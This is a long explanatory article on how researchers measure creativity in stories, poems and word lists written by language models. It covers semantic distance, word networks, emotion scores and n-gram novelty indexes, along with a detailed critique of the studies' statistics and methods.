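The study compared 100,000 English-speaking visitors to the DAT website, balanced for age and sex, with nine models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3, Gemini Pro, Vicuna, Pythia, StableLM and RedPajama. Each model produced 500 lists in separate conversations at its default temperature. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, Gemini Pro scored about the same as the average person, and GPT-4 Turbo scored clearly lower than GPT-4. Every model scored higher with the DAT instructions than when asked only to "make a list of 10 words", so the models were responding to the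 request for unrelated words.

These models repeated themselves, like the models in Schapiro and colleagues' study. GPT-4 Turbo included "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, and GPT-4 included "microscope" in 70%. The most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues then raised GPT-4's temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 to 1.5. Its scores rose with each increase, reaching an average of 85.6, which was higher than 72% of people's scores. GPT-4 also repeated words less often at higher temperatures, so it was not scoring higher by reusing one good list. Telling GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to vary the words' etymology also raised their scores. Telling them to use opposites lowered their scores, as one would expect, because words like "light" and "darkness" are close in meaning.

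In a larger set of models released up to June 2025, several scored higher than the average person, but none averaged higher than the top-scoring half of people. The comparison with the top half favours people, because it leaves out their lower scores but includes all of each model's. Newer models may have caught up with that half, since GPT-5.4 scored highly in Schapiro and colleagues' study, but that study used a different combination of embeddings.

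### Models' stories, synopses and haikus

For the writing tasks, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna. Each model wrote 100 texts of each of three kinds, from prompts that left almost everything open:

- "Invent a haiku" (a three-line poem of 17 syllables).
- "Invent the synopsis of a movie", in no more than 50 words.
- "Invent a flash fiction" (a very short story), in no more than 200 words.

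The human haikus came from a poetry website and the human synopses from a random sample of The Movie Database. The study had no human flash fiction, so it can compare models' stories with each other but not with stories by people.

GPT-4 had a higher DSI than GPT-3.5 on all three tasks, and people had a higher DSI than both models on haikus and synopses. Raising GPT-4's temperature increased its DSI on synopses and flash fiction but not on haikus. The increase for synopses was small but statistically significant.

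Neither of the human comparisons is entirely fair. People wrote the synopses to promote real films, whereas the models had to invent a film in 50 words. The people who wrote the haikus may have scored higher partly because they followed the rules less closely. Haikus are traditionally about nature, and Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that the human ones were further in meaning from the word "nature" than those GPT-4 wrote at lower temperatures. A haiku about a traffic jam might get a higher DSI than one about a pond because it is less typical, without being any better.

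A second measure, Lempel–Ziv complexity, gave a different result for synopses. It comes from data compression and counts the distinct strings of characters in a text, adjusted for length, so less repetitive texts score higher. People scored higher than the models on haikus but lower on synopses, the reverse of the DSI result. A claim that people write more creative synopses would therefore depend on the choice of measure.

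Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also calculated DSI differently from Johnson and colleagues. By their description, they removed common words and compared each word only with the next one. In the alien story above, this would leave three pairs (letter and grandmother, grandmother and alien, alien and war) and give a score of 0.67 instead of 0.73. So the two studies' scores are not comparable, and Johnson and colleagues' evidence that DSI agrees with readers' judgments applies only indirectly to the version used on the models.

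Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues conclude from these results that the DAT scores carry over to creative writing, which is a lot to infer from three models. They add that GPT-4, as a judge, ranked the three models' flash fiction in the same order as DSI did. But two unrelated rankings of three models have a one in six chance of matching, and GPT-4 ranked its own stories first.

They acknowledge that DSI still needs testing against human ratings of models' writing. The closest evidence comes from *The Language of Creativity* (Orwig and colleagues, 2024), which collected creativity ratings of 600 short stories by people and GPT-3. Stories with more semantic diversity and more perceptual detail (such as descriptions of what characters see or hear) were rated higher, and the same was true of another 120 stories by GPT-4. This suggests that distance between ideas also matters to readers of models'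 stories, at least in combination with vivid detail.

### Incoherent stories

Johnson and colleagues doubt that DSI could distinguish a highly creative text from a collection of random words, which would also be far apart in meaning. Using DSI to score creativity assumes that the writer has connected the distant ideas, but DSI does not measure whether they are connected.

Rastelli, Greco and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics of semantic control underlying generative storytelling*, tested a related measure on deliberately random stories. They gave 24 people sets of three words and asked each person for eight ordinary stories, eight creative ones and eight random ones, which were supposed to be novel but inappropriate. Six raters confirmed that the participants had largely followed these instructions.

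Rastelli and colleagues measured the semantic distance between the three given words and the other words in each story. Distances were larger in creative stories than in ordinary ones, but did not differ significantly between creative and random stories. The measure detected novelty but could not reliably separate creativity from nonsense, although a study of only 24 people could have missed a small difference.

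A second measure could distinguish creative stories from random ones. Rastelli and colleagues hid the given words from BERT and calculated how unexpected each one was in its place. This "surprise" is −ln(p), where p is the probability BERT assigns to the hidden word. A probability of 0.5 gives a surprise of 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The words were more surprising in random stories than in creative ones, and about equally surprising in creative and ordinary stories. These results suggest that creative stories combine distant ideas using words that still make sense in context.

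GPT-4's DSI rises with temperature, but the increase could come from fresher ideas or less coherent sentences, since either would raise DSI. Companies also set different default temperatures, which complicates comparisons between models. A researcher who finds that one model has a higher DSI should check that its stories still make sense before calling it more creative.

### Length, plot and repetition

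Very short texts are a problem for DSI because scores rise with length up to at least 30 words, and a haiku is much shorter than that. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues reduced the problem by checking that all the haikus had 17 syllables and by matching the lengths of the other texts. A study that lets one model write 40 words and another 400 would need a similar control.

DSI also contains almost no information about plot. In Johnson and colleagues' version, BERT processes one sentence at a time and the average covers every pair of words, so the order of the sentences has no effect. A detective story would get the same score if the sentence naming the murderer were moved to the beginning and the one in which someone finds the body were moved to the end. DSI can't show whether events follow from one another, whether a character changes or whether the ending is a cliché.

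Finally, DSI scores each story separately. If a model wrote the story of the grandmother and the aliens a hundred times with different names, every version would score about as well as the first, so the repetition would hardly change the average. Schapiro and colleagues distinguish "point creativity", the ability to connect distant concepts in one response, from "distributional creativity", the ability to give different responses each time. A high average DSI is at most evidence of point creativity. Models seem to be weaker at distributional creativity, since *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* found that their stories are more alike than people's.

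## Word networks and emotion scores

DSI averages over every pair of words in a story, whether or not the writer connected them. A word network records some of the connections by linking a text's meaningful words when they are close in the grammar of a sentence. A few numbers can describe the network's shape, and researchers often add scores for how many emotional words the text contains. For short stories by people, these numbers predict readers' creativity ratings fairly well. The main study to apply them to models' stories found many differences from people's stories, but some probably reflect the stories' length or how the researchers prepared the data.

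### From sentences to a network

The technical name, textual forma mentis network, comes from the Latin for "mindset shape". The method dates from 2020, when *Text-mining forma mentis networks reconstruct public perception of the STEM gender gap* used it to study social media posts. Haim, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts*, applied it to stories by people and models. Their software, EmoAtlas, works in five steps:

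1. It parses each sentence into a tree, in which every word hangs from the word it depends on. In "The widow mailed a letter", both "widow" and "letter" hang from "mailed".
2. It ignores words with little meaning of their own, such as "the", and links any two remaining words that are at most three steps apart on the tree. "Widow" and "letter" are two steps apart, by way of "mailed".
3. It merges the networks of all the sentences.
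4. It reduces words to their base forms, so "mailed" and "mailing" both become "mail". A word that occurs in several sentences becomes a single point that joins them.
5. It adds links between synonyms, which it looks up in a database called WordNet. This step is optional, but Haim and colleagues used it.

An older method, the co-occurrence network, links words that are near each other in the text. It would miss the main point of "The widow, despite forty years of storms and unanswered letters, loved the sea", because eight words separate "widow" from "loved", even though the two are one step apart on the syntax tree.

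The network also loses a lot of information. Haim and colleagues explain the importance of grammar with two sentences, "Peter gave a flower to the cow" and "The cow gave a flower to Peter", but both produce the same network, because all the meaningful words in each sentence are within three steps of one another and the links have no direction. As with DSI, the order of a story's sentences makes no difference either.

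### Measuring the shape of a network

A three-sentence story is enough to show the usual measures: "The widow mailed a letter. The letter frightened a sailor. The sailor burned the ship." Each sentence forms a triangle, and the repeated words join the triangles together:

```
widow           frighten           burn
  |  \          /      \          /  |
  |   letter ------------- sailor    |
  |  /                            \  |
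mail                               ship
```

- The average shortest path length is the smallest number of links between two words, averaged over all pairs. "Widow" is one link from "mail" and three from "ship". The distances for the 21 pairs add up to 37, so the average is 37/21, or 1.76.
- The diameter is the longest of these shortest paths, which is 3.
- The clustering coefficient measures how often a word's neighbours are also linked to each other. For a word with k neighbours and e links among them, it is 2e/(k(k − 1)). "Letter" has four neighbours with two links among them, so it scores 4/12, or 0.33. "Sailor" scores the same and the other five words score 1, for an average of 0.81.
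- Degree centrality is the number of links a word has, divided by the number it could have. "Letter" has four out of a possible six, or 0.67. The average over all seven words is 0.43.
- The largest connected component is the biggest group of words that links join together. Here it contains all seven. A fourth sentence, "Rain fell", would add two words joined only to each other, and the largest component would still have seven words. Haim and colleagues record its inverse, 1/7 or 0.14, so a higher value means a smaller component.

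All these measures depend on length. The table shows what happens when the story stops after its second sentence.

| Measure | First two sentences | All three sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortest path length | 1.40 | 1.76 |
| Diameter | 2 | 3 |
| Average clustering | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Average degree centrality | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Words in the largest component | 5 | 7 |

Networks built from real stories are larger. Passaro, Haim and Stella (2026), in *How to predict creativity ratings from written narratives*, analysed short stories by people and found that their networks had an average of 25 words and 61 links, with an average path length of 2.3, a diameter of 5 and clustering of 0.68.

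### Network distance and remote ideas

Haim and colleagues treat distance in the network as a stand-in for the remote associations in Mednick's theory. This is doubtful, because the network contains almost no information about what the words mean. Replacing "sailor" with "volcano" throughout the story above would make it much stranger and change its DSI, but the network would keep the same shape. Path length in a story mostly measures how the writer spread words over sentences. "Widow" and "ship" are three links apart only because no sentence mentions both. Adding "The widow watched the ship" would reduce the distance to one, although the two ideas would be no closer in meaning.

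A story's network also differs from the networks psychologists use to study memory, which they infer from tasks such as naming as many animals as possible. Shorter paths tend to go with creativity in memory networks, because a person can get from one idea to another quickly, but Passaro and colleagues point out that in story networks longer paths do. A researcher who read a story's network as a map of its writer's memory could therefore mistake a more creative story for a less creative one.

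*Cognitive Networks for Knowledge Modeling* (Haim and Stella, 2026) describes such networks as indirect tools even for studying people, because nobody can directly observe how a person's mind stores words. Inferences about a language model are even less direct, so it is safer to treat the network as a description of the text.

### Emotion scores

EmoAtlas also scores each text for eight emotions: joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. It uses EmoLex, a list of words that people associate with each emotion. When a writer negates a word, as in "not happy", the program replaces the word with its opposite before counting.

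The score for each emotion is a z-score, which compares the text with words drawn at random from the list:

z = (observed count − expected count)/standard deviation of the random counts

Suppose that 15% of the words on the list express joy, and that a story contains 20 words from the list. Twenty words drawn at random from the list would include three joyful words on average, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 1.6. If the story has seven joyful words, its z-score is (7 − 3)/1.6 = 2.5. Scores above 1.96 or below −1.96 count as statistically significant.

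Longer texts get more extreme scores, even when the proportion of emotional words is the same. If the story were twice as long, with 14 joyful words out of 40, its z-score would be 3.5. A model's stories can therefore seem more emotional than people's stories just because they are longer.

Random words are also an odd baseline for fiction. In the human stories that Passaro and colleagues analysed, the average z-score was 1.64 for anticipation, 1.25 for joy and −0.67 for anger. Nearly half the stories had significantly more anticipation than the baseline, so a high anticipation score alone does not make a story unusual.

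The scores reflect the emotions associated with a writer's words, which can differ from the feeling of the story. In one story that all four human raters gave the top mark, a husband finds a gun in his wife's luggage on the way to a cruise. She admits that she was going to kill him, and he is delighted, because he was planning to kill her too. A program that counts words such as "gun" and "kill" may well score this comic story as fearful.

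### The three-word story task

For Johnson and colleagues' work on DSI, 153 online workers wrote the human stories, seven each. They used a task devised by Prabhakaran and colleagues, in which the writer must include three given words, such as "organ", "empire" and "comply", in a very short story. The workers had four minutes to write each story of four to six sentences. The task is easy to repeat with a model, and giving everyone the same words makes the stories comparable. But such short stories leave little room for a plot, and the given words partly determine the vocabulary that the software measures.

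Four people rated the stories from 1 (very uncreative) to 5 (very creative). They were told not to focus too much on length or the quality of the English. They could consider how creatively the writer used the three words, how emotive, descriptive or humorous the story was, and how much it "came alive".

Haim and colleagues kept the 997 human stories that all four people had rated. They then collected 1,071 stories each from GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, using the same seven sets of words and nearly the same instructions. They asked for a "distinct" story each time because the model otherwise continued the previous one. GPT-3.5 wrote the seven stories of each simulated participant in one chat, so its stories are not fully independent and the effective sample size is smaller than 1,071.

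The model raters were four separate runs of GPT-3.5 and four of Sonnet. Each model rated the human stories and its own. Four runs of one model are much more alike than four people. The human raters first ranked ten stories to get a sense of the range, then rated the rest, while the models received one story at a time, with shorter instructions. The instructions may partly explain any difference in the ratings.

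Haim and colleagues went too far in calling the assessment of models' creativity from the text they produce "apparently an unexplored research direction". They posted their first version, which covered only GPT-3.5, on 30 November 2024. Earlier that month, *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation* (2024) had compared 60 models with 60 people on a similar five-sentence task and scored the stories automatically. Orwig and colleagues had also published their study of semantic diversity in stories by people and GPT-3 that year, and Beguš had compared models' stories with people's in 2023. *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing* also studies models' stories, but it compares style through how often writers use the most common words, which is a better guide to who wrote a text than to how creative it is. Haim and colleagues' more distinctive contribution was to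 use word networks and emotion scores, and to examine what different raters seemed to reward.

### How the models' stories differed

Human stories averaged 71 words, compared with 121 for GPT-3.5 and 54 for Sonnet. The table shows how each model's stories compared with the human ones in Haim and colleagues' tests.

| Feature | GPT-3.5 | Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortest path length | Shorter | Shorter |
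| Diameter | No significant difference | Smaller |
| Clustering | Higher | Higher |
| Degree centrality | Lower | Higher |
| Largest connected component | Smaller | Smaller |
| Joy, trust | Higher | No significant difference |
| Anticipation | Higher | No significant difference |
| Surprise | Higher | Higher |
| Anger | No significant difference | Higher |
| Fear | Lower | Higher |
| Disgust | Lower | Lower |
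| Sadness | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The article's text does not match its own results in two places. Haim and colleagues write in their discussion that both models showed more joy and trust than people, but this is true only of GPT-3.5. They also describe Sonnet's largest components as larger than people's, but the number they report is the inverse of the size, so Sonnet's higher value (0.34, compared with 0.13 for people) means its components were smaller.

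Length could explain all the network differences between Sonnet's stories and people's. Cutting the story about the widow from three sentences to two shortened its paths, reduced its diameter and largest component, and raised its clustering and degree centrality. Sonnet's stories were about a quarter shorter than people's and differed from them in the same five ways. Their structure may also differ for reasons other than length, but detecting this would require comparing stories of the same length or adjusting for word count.

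For GPT-3.5, the problem seems to be scaling. Its stories were much longer than people's, so the explanation above doesn't work. Haim and colleagues converted every feature to a scale from 0 to 1, and their appendix gives a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1 within each set of stories, so they must have scaled each set separately. One extreme story could then change the scores of all the others in its set.

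The diameter shows the effect most clearly because it is always a whole number. The median score was 0.40 for people and 0.36 for GPT-3.5, but both medians appear to be 4 steps above the minimum, on a range of 10 for people and 11 for GPT-3.5. Converting the average scores back to diameters gives about 4.9 for people, close to the 5 that Passaro and colleagues report, and at least 5.4 for GPT-3.5, since no diameter can be less than 1. By this calculation, which is not in the article, GPT-3.5's networks were wider than people's, as one would expect from longer stories. The published test found no significant difference, probably because it used the scaled numbers.

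Scaling may also explain why GPT-3.5's stories had smaller connected components despite having 70% more words. The emotion scores have the same problem, so it is unclear how much more joyful GPT-3.5's stories would be at equal length. The extra joy is still believable, because the gap was large (0.51 compared with 0.36 on the scaled scores) and the stories fit it. In one that GPT-3.5 rated highly, a petrol station runs dry and its owner saves the town by converting the pumps to sustainable fuel.

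### Which features predicted the ratings

On the human stories, GPT-3.5's ratings in Haim and colleagues' study correlated with people's at 0.40, and Sonnet's at only 0.16. GPT-3.5's ratings therefore account for 16% of the variation in people's ratings, and Sonnet's for less than 3%. Haim and colleagues had expected the newer model to agree with people more closely, and they suggest in one passage that it may, although their correlations show the opposite. GPT-3.5 gave the story about the murderous couple an average of 2, and Sonnet gave it a 4.

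To find out what each rater rewarded, Haim and colleagues sorted the ratings into low, middle and high, then trained a classifier to predict the category from a story's word count, network features and emotion scores. They used XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They then used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered each prediction. The table compares XGBoost's accuracy with that of logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a fixed weight.

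| Who rated which stories | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rated human stories | 61.7% | 49.2% | Word count, largest component, path length |
| GPT-3.5 rated human stories | 71.6% | 54.3% | Path length, clustering, largest component |
| GPT-3.5 rated its own | 75.2% | 74.1% | Joy, anger, anticipation |
| Sonnet rated human stories | 91.5% | 60.2% | Joy, clustering, anger |
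| Sonnet rated its own | 99.6% | 85.7% | Joy, clustering, degree centrality |

Haim and colleagues conclude that people's ratings depend mainly on structure, as do GPT-3.5's ratings of human stories, but that GPT-3.5's ratings of its own stories depend on emotion instead. Their abstract reports that Sonnet's ratings of its own stories also depend on emotion, but their detailed results are more mixed, and network and emotion features both rank near the top.

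### The same story four times

An accuracy of 99.6% is suspicious for a judgement as subjective as creativity. It is probably this high because Haim and colleagues pooled the ratings. Each of Sonnet's 1,071 stories appears four times in the data, once for each run, with identical features, for a total of 4,284 rows.

The classifier correctly labelled 3,672 of these rows as "high" and missed almost none, so about 3,672 of Sonnet's ratings of its own stories were high, or 85.7% of the total. A program that always answered "high" would therefore be right 85.7% of the time. Logistic regression, the simpler method, scored exactly the same, so it had apparently learned nothing useful from the features.

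XGBoost's performance may be inflated because copies of the same story could have appeared in both the training and test data. Haim and colleagues used fourfold cross-validation, which divides the data into quarters, trains the classifier on three and tests it on the fourth, and repeats this for each quarter. They do not mention keeping the four copies of a story together. If the copies were divided at random, the chance that all four would land in the same quarter is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. For the other 98.4% of rows, the training data would have included the same story, along with a rating from the same model.

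If Sonnet always gave a story the same rating, a classifier that memorised the stories and their ratings would get those 98.4% right. If it guessed "high" for the rest, its accuracy would be 0.984 + 0.016 × 0.857, or 99.8%, close to the reported 99.6%. Haim and colleagues do not make this calculation, and it does not prove that the classifier worked this way. But a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar rows in its training data, scored 99.2%, and for a repeated story the most similar row is another copy of it.

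If this explanation is right, the accuracies in the table partly measure how consistently each rater repeats a rating. People often disagree about a story, so memorising one person's rating helps only modestly in predicting another's, whereas Sonnet's ratings of the same story differ so rarely that memorising one is nearly enough to predict the rest. Haim and colleagues also chose XGBoost because it was the most accurate of 12 classifiers overall, which would favour whichever classifier memorised best.

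They say they wanted to describe these particular stories, not to predict ratings of new ones. Memorising would distort the description too, because SHAP shows which features a classifier relies on, and a classifier that recognises stories would rely on whatever distinguishes one story from another. Path length and clustering are useful for telling stories apart because they take many different values, whether or not raters care about them. Repeating the analysis with all copies of a story in the same quarter of the data would show how much of the result remains.

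GPT-3.5 never rated its own stories 1 or 2, so Haim and colleagues redefined "low" as 3, "middle" as 4 and "high" as 5. By the same arithmetic as before, about 74.3% of the ratings were in the middle category, so XGBoost's accuracy of 75.2% is barely better than always guessing "middle". The area under the ROC curve was 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, so the features contained some information. Still, the claim that GPT-3.5 rates its own stories by their emotions depends on a classifier that could hardly predict those ratings.

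### A better test on the human stories

Passaro and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier study, avoided the repetition by giving each story one average rating. They used 1,029 of the human stories, leaving out those that lacked one of the three words, and compared ten prediction methods.

Passaro and colleagues' predictions from network features and emotion scores together had an average rank correlation of about 0.64 with people's ratings, and were off by about 0.58 points on the five-point scale. Network features alone reached a correlation of 0.63, and emotion scores alone reached 0.38. When the researchers shuffled the features between stories, the correlation fell to about zero, so word networks do contain information about which stories people find creative.

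The ranking of the prediction methods also changed. In Haim and colleagues' study, a single decision tree ranked second of the 12 methods at predicting people's ratings, well ahead of logistic regression. Here a single tree was among the worst, and linear methods were only slightly behind the best. One would expect this if the trees in the first study had benefited from repeated stories, but the two studies also set up their trees differently and predicted different things (a category and an average).

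Most of the useful information came from the size of the network. Stories whose networks had more words and links got higher predicted ratings, as did those with lower density (the share of possible links that are present). Longer texts tend to have larger, less dense networks. In the first study, word count was the strongest predictor of people's ratings, although the raters had been told not to focus on length. Passaro and colleagues did not test word count alone, so it is unclear how much the network adds to it.

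Parsing seems to add little. Networks that ignored grammar and linked words close together on the page reached correlations of about 0.61 from their structure, compared with 0.63 for parsed networks. Parsed networks were consistently better, but the average error differed by only about 0.01 points. Combining parsed networks with embeddings may be more useful. The article that introduced the software, *EmoAtlas* (2025), reports a correlation of 0.63 from networks, emotion scores and BERT together, compared with about 0.50 from either approach alone. This suggests that grammar and meaning both contribute, although the better methods in the later study did as well without BERT.

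The two analyses of the human stories also disagree about how particular features relate to creativity. Haim and colleagues say that trust raised a story's predicted creativity, whereas Passaro and colleagues found that it lowered it. Haim and colleagues also associate higher degree centrality with more creative stories. Averaged over all the words in a network, degree centrality is the same as density, which Passaro and colleagues associate with less creative stories. The two studies used almost the same stories and raters, so the opposite results probably come from the repeated rows, the choice of other features or the way the methods combine them. Until someone resolves this, there is little reason to treat a high trust score in a model's story as a sign of high or low creativity.

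Averaging the ratings hides some differences between raters. When Passaro and colleagues predicted each of the four raters' scores separately, larger and sparser networks were associated with higher ratings for all four, and lower trust scores with higher ratings for three. For the fourth, the six most influential features all described the network, and emotion hardly mattered.

### From the raters back to the writers

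The classifiers relate a story's features to its rating, so at best they explain how the raters judged. Haim and colleagues go further and suggest that GPT-3.5 works under a different "cognitive framework" when it writes than when it judges human stories. They base this on the finding that different features predicted its ratings of its own stories and of human ones. But that difference could come from the stories. If most of GPT-3.5's stories had similar networks, network features could not predict how it rated them, even if it gave structure a lot of weight.

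No person rated any of the models' stories, as Haim and colleagues acknowledge. Sonnet gave a high rating to about 86% of its own stories but to fewer than two-thirds of the human ones, and GPT-3.5 also rated its own stories higher. Without ratings from independent readers, it is unclear whether the models were biased towards their own writing or wrote better stories than the online workers, who had four minutes to write.

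The predictions from the human stories can't fill the gap either. Passaro and colleagues' results show that people's stories with larger networks tend to get higher ratings, possibly because a person who writes more in four minutes has more ideas or is trying harder. A model can write 121 words as easily as 54, and a user can ask for either, so the size of its network may not indicate ideas or effort. A formula trained on people's stories would probably give GPT-3.5 higher scores for being long-winded.

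## Overlap with existing writing

DSI and word networks use only the words of the story itself, so a model that reproduced a Chekhov story word for word would score as well as the original. Other measures estimate how much of a text already appears in earlier writing. They test novelty more directly than the measures above, but they mostly test the novelty of phrases, and new phrases can still be bad.

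The simplest of these measures counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024), by Merrill, Smith and Elazar, calculates the share of a text's n-grams that do not occur in a large reference collection of texts, for each n. This share rises with n, from almost zero for single words to almost 100% for runs of 100 words, unless someone copied them. A researcher who wants one number therefore has to pick a length or combine several.

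### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, combine them. Their reference corpus is RedPajama, which contains 900 million English web documents. The Creativity Index takes four steps:

1. A program finds every run of words in the text, down to a minimum length such as five, that also occurs in the corpus.
2. For a given minimum length L, it marks every word that lies inside a matching run of L or more words.
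3. It calculates the share of words left unmarked, which Lu and colleagues call L-uniqueness.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for larger values of L and adds up the shares.

The sentence "My aunt keeps a glacier at the end of the garden and nobody has ever asked her to move it." has 20 words. Suppose its only overlaps of five or more words with the corpus are "at the end of the garden and" (seven words) and "nobody has ever asked her" (five words).

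| Minimum length L | Runs that count | Words covered | L-uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Both | 12 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| 6 | The seven-word run | 7 | 13/20 = 0.65 |
| 7 | The seven-word run | 7 | 13/20 = 0.65 |
| 8 | Neither | 0 | 20/20 = 1.00 |

The index over these four lengths is 0.40 + 0.65 + 0.65 + 1.00 = 2.70, out of a possible 4.

The published formula gives no upper limit for L, but the sum needs one. L-uniqueness stays at 1 for every length beyond the longest match, so without a limit the total would grow forever. The choice of limit also affects percentage comparisons. If another sentence scored 2.00 over the same four lengths, the sentence about the glacier would be 35% ahead. Adding four more lengths at which both score 1 would cut that lead to 12%. Saying that one writer's index is 50% higher than another's therefore means little unless the range of lengths is also given.

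A 500-word story has 123,256 runs of at least five words, so checking every one would be slow. Lu and colleagues' search program, DJ Search, needs at most 1,000 checks, two per word, because each check moves either the start or the end of the run forward, and neither ever moves back. For example, once the program has found "at the end of the garden and" in the corpus, "the end of the garden and" must be there too, so it skips to testing "the end of the garden and nobody".

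Famous books are another problem because the web is full of copies, and any text in the corpus scores zero. Before scoring an older human text, Lu and colleagues removed from the corpus every document that copied, quoted or cited it.

### Verbatim and near-meaning matches

DJ Search can also use Word Mover's Distance to catch close paraphrases that a verbatim search would miss, such as "at the bottom of the yard" for "at the end of the garden". It measures how far the words of one phrase would have to move, in embedding space, to become the words of the other. It is fairly quick to compute because the program can calculate the distance between every pair of words in advance. Even so, the program searches for paraphrases only when it finds no exact match, and only in the documents most similar to the text.

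Allowing paraphrases matters most for long runs. At L = 11, few exact matches remain, and the gap in L-uniqueness between people's novels and those of the model OLMo was 3.7 percentage points with exact matches alone and 16.3 points with paraphrases included. Some of the model's long phrases were new in wording but close in meaning to something on the web.

### Professional authors against models

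Lu and colleagues compared text from language models with published novels, popular modern poems and famous speeches. Each model continued the opening sentence of a human text for several paragraphs. The models, all now old, were GPT-3, ChatGPT, LLaMA 2 Chat, Tulu 2 and OLMo Instruct. With exact matching, the index for human texts was higher by 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches, which averages to the often-quoted 66%. For novels, the difference grew to about 103% when paraphrases also counted as matches.

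The human writers were professionals and historical figures, so the result doesn't show how the average person would score. Published books also differ on the index, with *The Hunger Games* scoring 35% higher than *Twilight*. The models hardly differed from one another (p = 0.09), which is a drawback if the index is meant to measure a trait. Telling ChatGPT to be "bold and creative" made no significant difference either.

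Lu and colleagues also compared three models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of further training that rewards responses people prefer. The index fell by 30% on average when only exact matches counted, and by 9% when paraphrases also counted. They suspect that this training teaches models a style people like, which would make the models' wording more uniform but change their content less.

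### The opposite result

In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a related measure and found that further training made a model's output *more* novel. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* cites the two studies as an example of contradictory findings about models' creativity.

Padmakumar and colleagues define originality as the share of a text's n-grams that do not occur in the model's own training data, for n = 4, 5 and 6. GPT-4o rates the text's quality, and the researchers convert the rating to a scale from 0 to 1. Novelty is the harmonic mean of the two:

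novelty = 2 × originality × quality/(originality + quality)

A text must be both original and well written to score well. One with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 gets 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

The table shows average novelty for n = 5 on three tasks, with 250 prompts each. The reference texts are those supplied with each set of prompts.

| Task | Reference texts | OLMo-7B before further training | OLMo-7B after |
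|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a short story | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Write a line of poetry | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Solve a problem with everyday objects | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Padmakumar and colleagues treat the reference texts as a stand-in for average human writing, and other papers have repeated that further training took the model past the human baseline. That claim is fair for poetry but false for the problems. The reference stories come from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, so the comparison for stories isn't with human writing.

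The quality score can't explain the conflict with Lu and colleagues, because originality alone also rose, from 0.37 to 0.42 on stories and from 0.41 to 0.71 on poetry. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the corpus could be responsible, since they searched the model's own training data and Lu and colleagues searched the general web. This is possible because a model closely imitates its training text after the first stage of training. Moving away from that text would raise originality as Padmakumar and colleagues measure it, even if the model moved towards phrases that are common elsewhere.

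The counting rules differ too. A nine-word match lowers the Creativity Index at every L from 5 to 9, so long matches do much more damage than short ones. Padmakumar and colleagues count runs of a single length at a time. Consider two 40-word passages, one with six separate five-word matches and the other with a single nine-word match:

| Measure | Six five-word matches | One nine-word match |
|---|---|---|
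| Share of five-word runs that are unseen | 30/36 = 0.83 | 31/36 = 0.86 |
| Creativity Index for L from 5 to 9 | 4.25 | 3.88 |

The second passage is more original by one measure and less original by the other. Both studies could be right about the same model if further training replaced its many short set phrases with a few long ones, but neither tested for this.

The tasks may also have contributed to the contradiction, since several paragraphs of a novel leave more room for habitual phrases than one line of verse. Padmakumar and colleagues also acknowledge that they had only one model to compare before and after training. A revised version of their work, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, adds the OLMo-2 models and still finds that further training raises novelty, but now attributes the gain to better quality. If that's right, much of the contradiction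 disappears, because the Creativity Index doesn't measure quality.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compared texts only by meaning. They searched the entire training corpora of two small model families, SmolLM and SmolLM2, for the passages closest in meaning to what the models wrote. They then divided each similarity score by the typical score for human text that was not in the corpus. Further training moved the models' answers away from the corpus, most clearly for SmolLM2. This fits Lu and colleagues' results, where the apparent harm from training shrank once paraphrases counted. But Davydov and colleagues tested the effect on maths problems, factual questions and rewriting, and their largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, so the effect may not hold for stories by large models.

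### Professional writers judge the phrases

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers whether they found unusual phrases creative, which none of these studies had asked people. The writers read 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker*, each about 400 words long, and 50 that OLMo and OLMo-2 had written from summaries of them. For each highlighted expression, they said whether it made sense on its own, fitted its context and was novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions. A small follow-up added ten passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, and the whole study collected 8,618 judgements.

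Saakyan and colleagues scored each expression's novelty by how improbable it was, given the word sequences in the OLMo models' training data. An expression one standard deviation higher in novelty had 1.96 times the odds of being judged creative. But even for the most novel quarter of expressions, about 91% of the judgements were "not creative".

That figure is less bad than it sounds because creative expressions are rare. The writers called only 7% of the highlighted expressions novel. If 7% of all expressions were creative and every one fell in the top quarter, 72% of that quarter would still be uncreative. A more serious problem is that about a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average phrase novelty. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer admired for showing a narrator's emotional disconnection. Its words are all ordinary, and its effect depends on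 the story around it.

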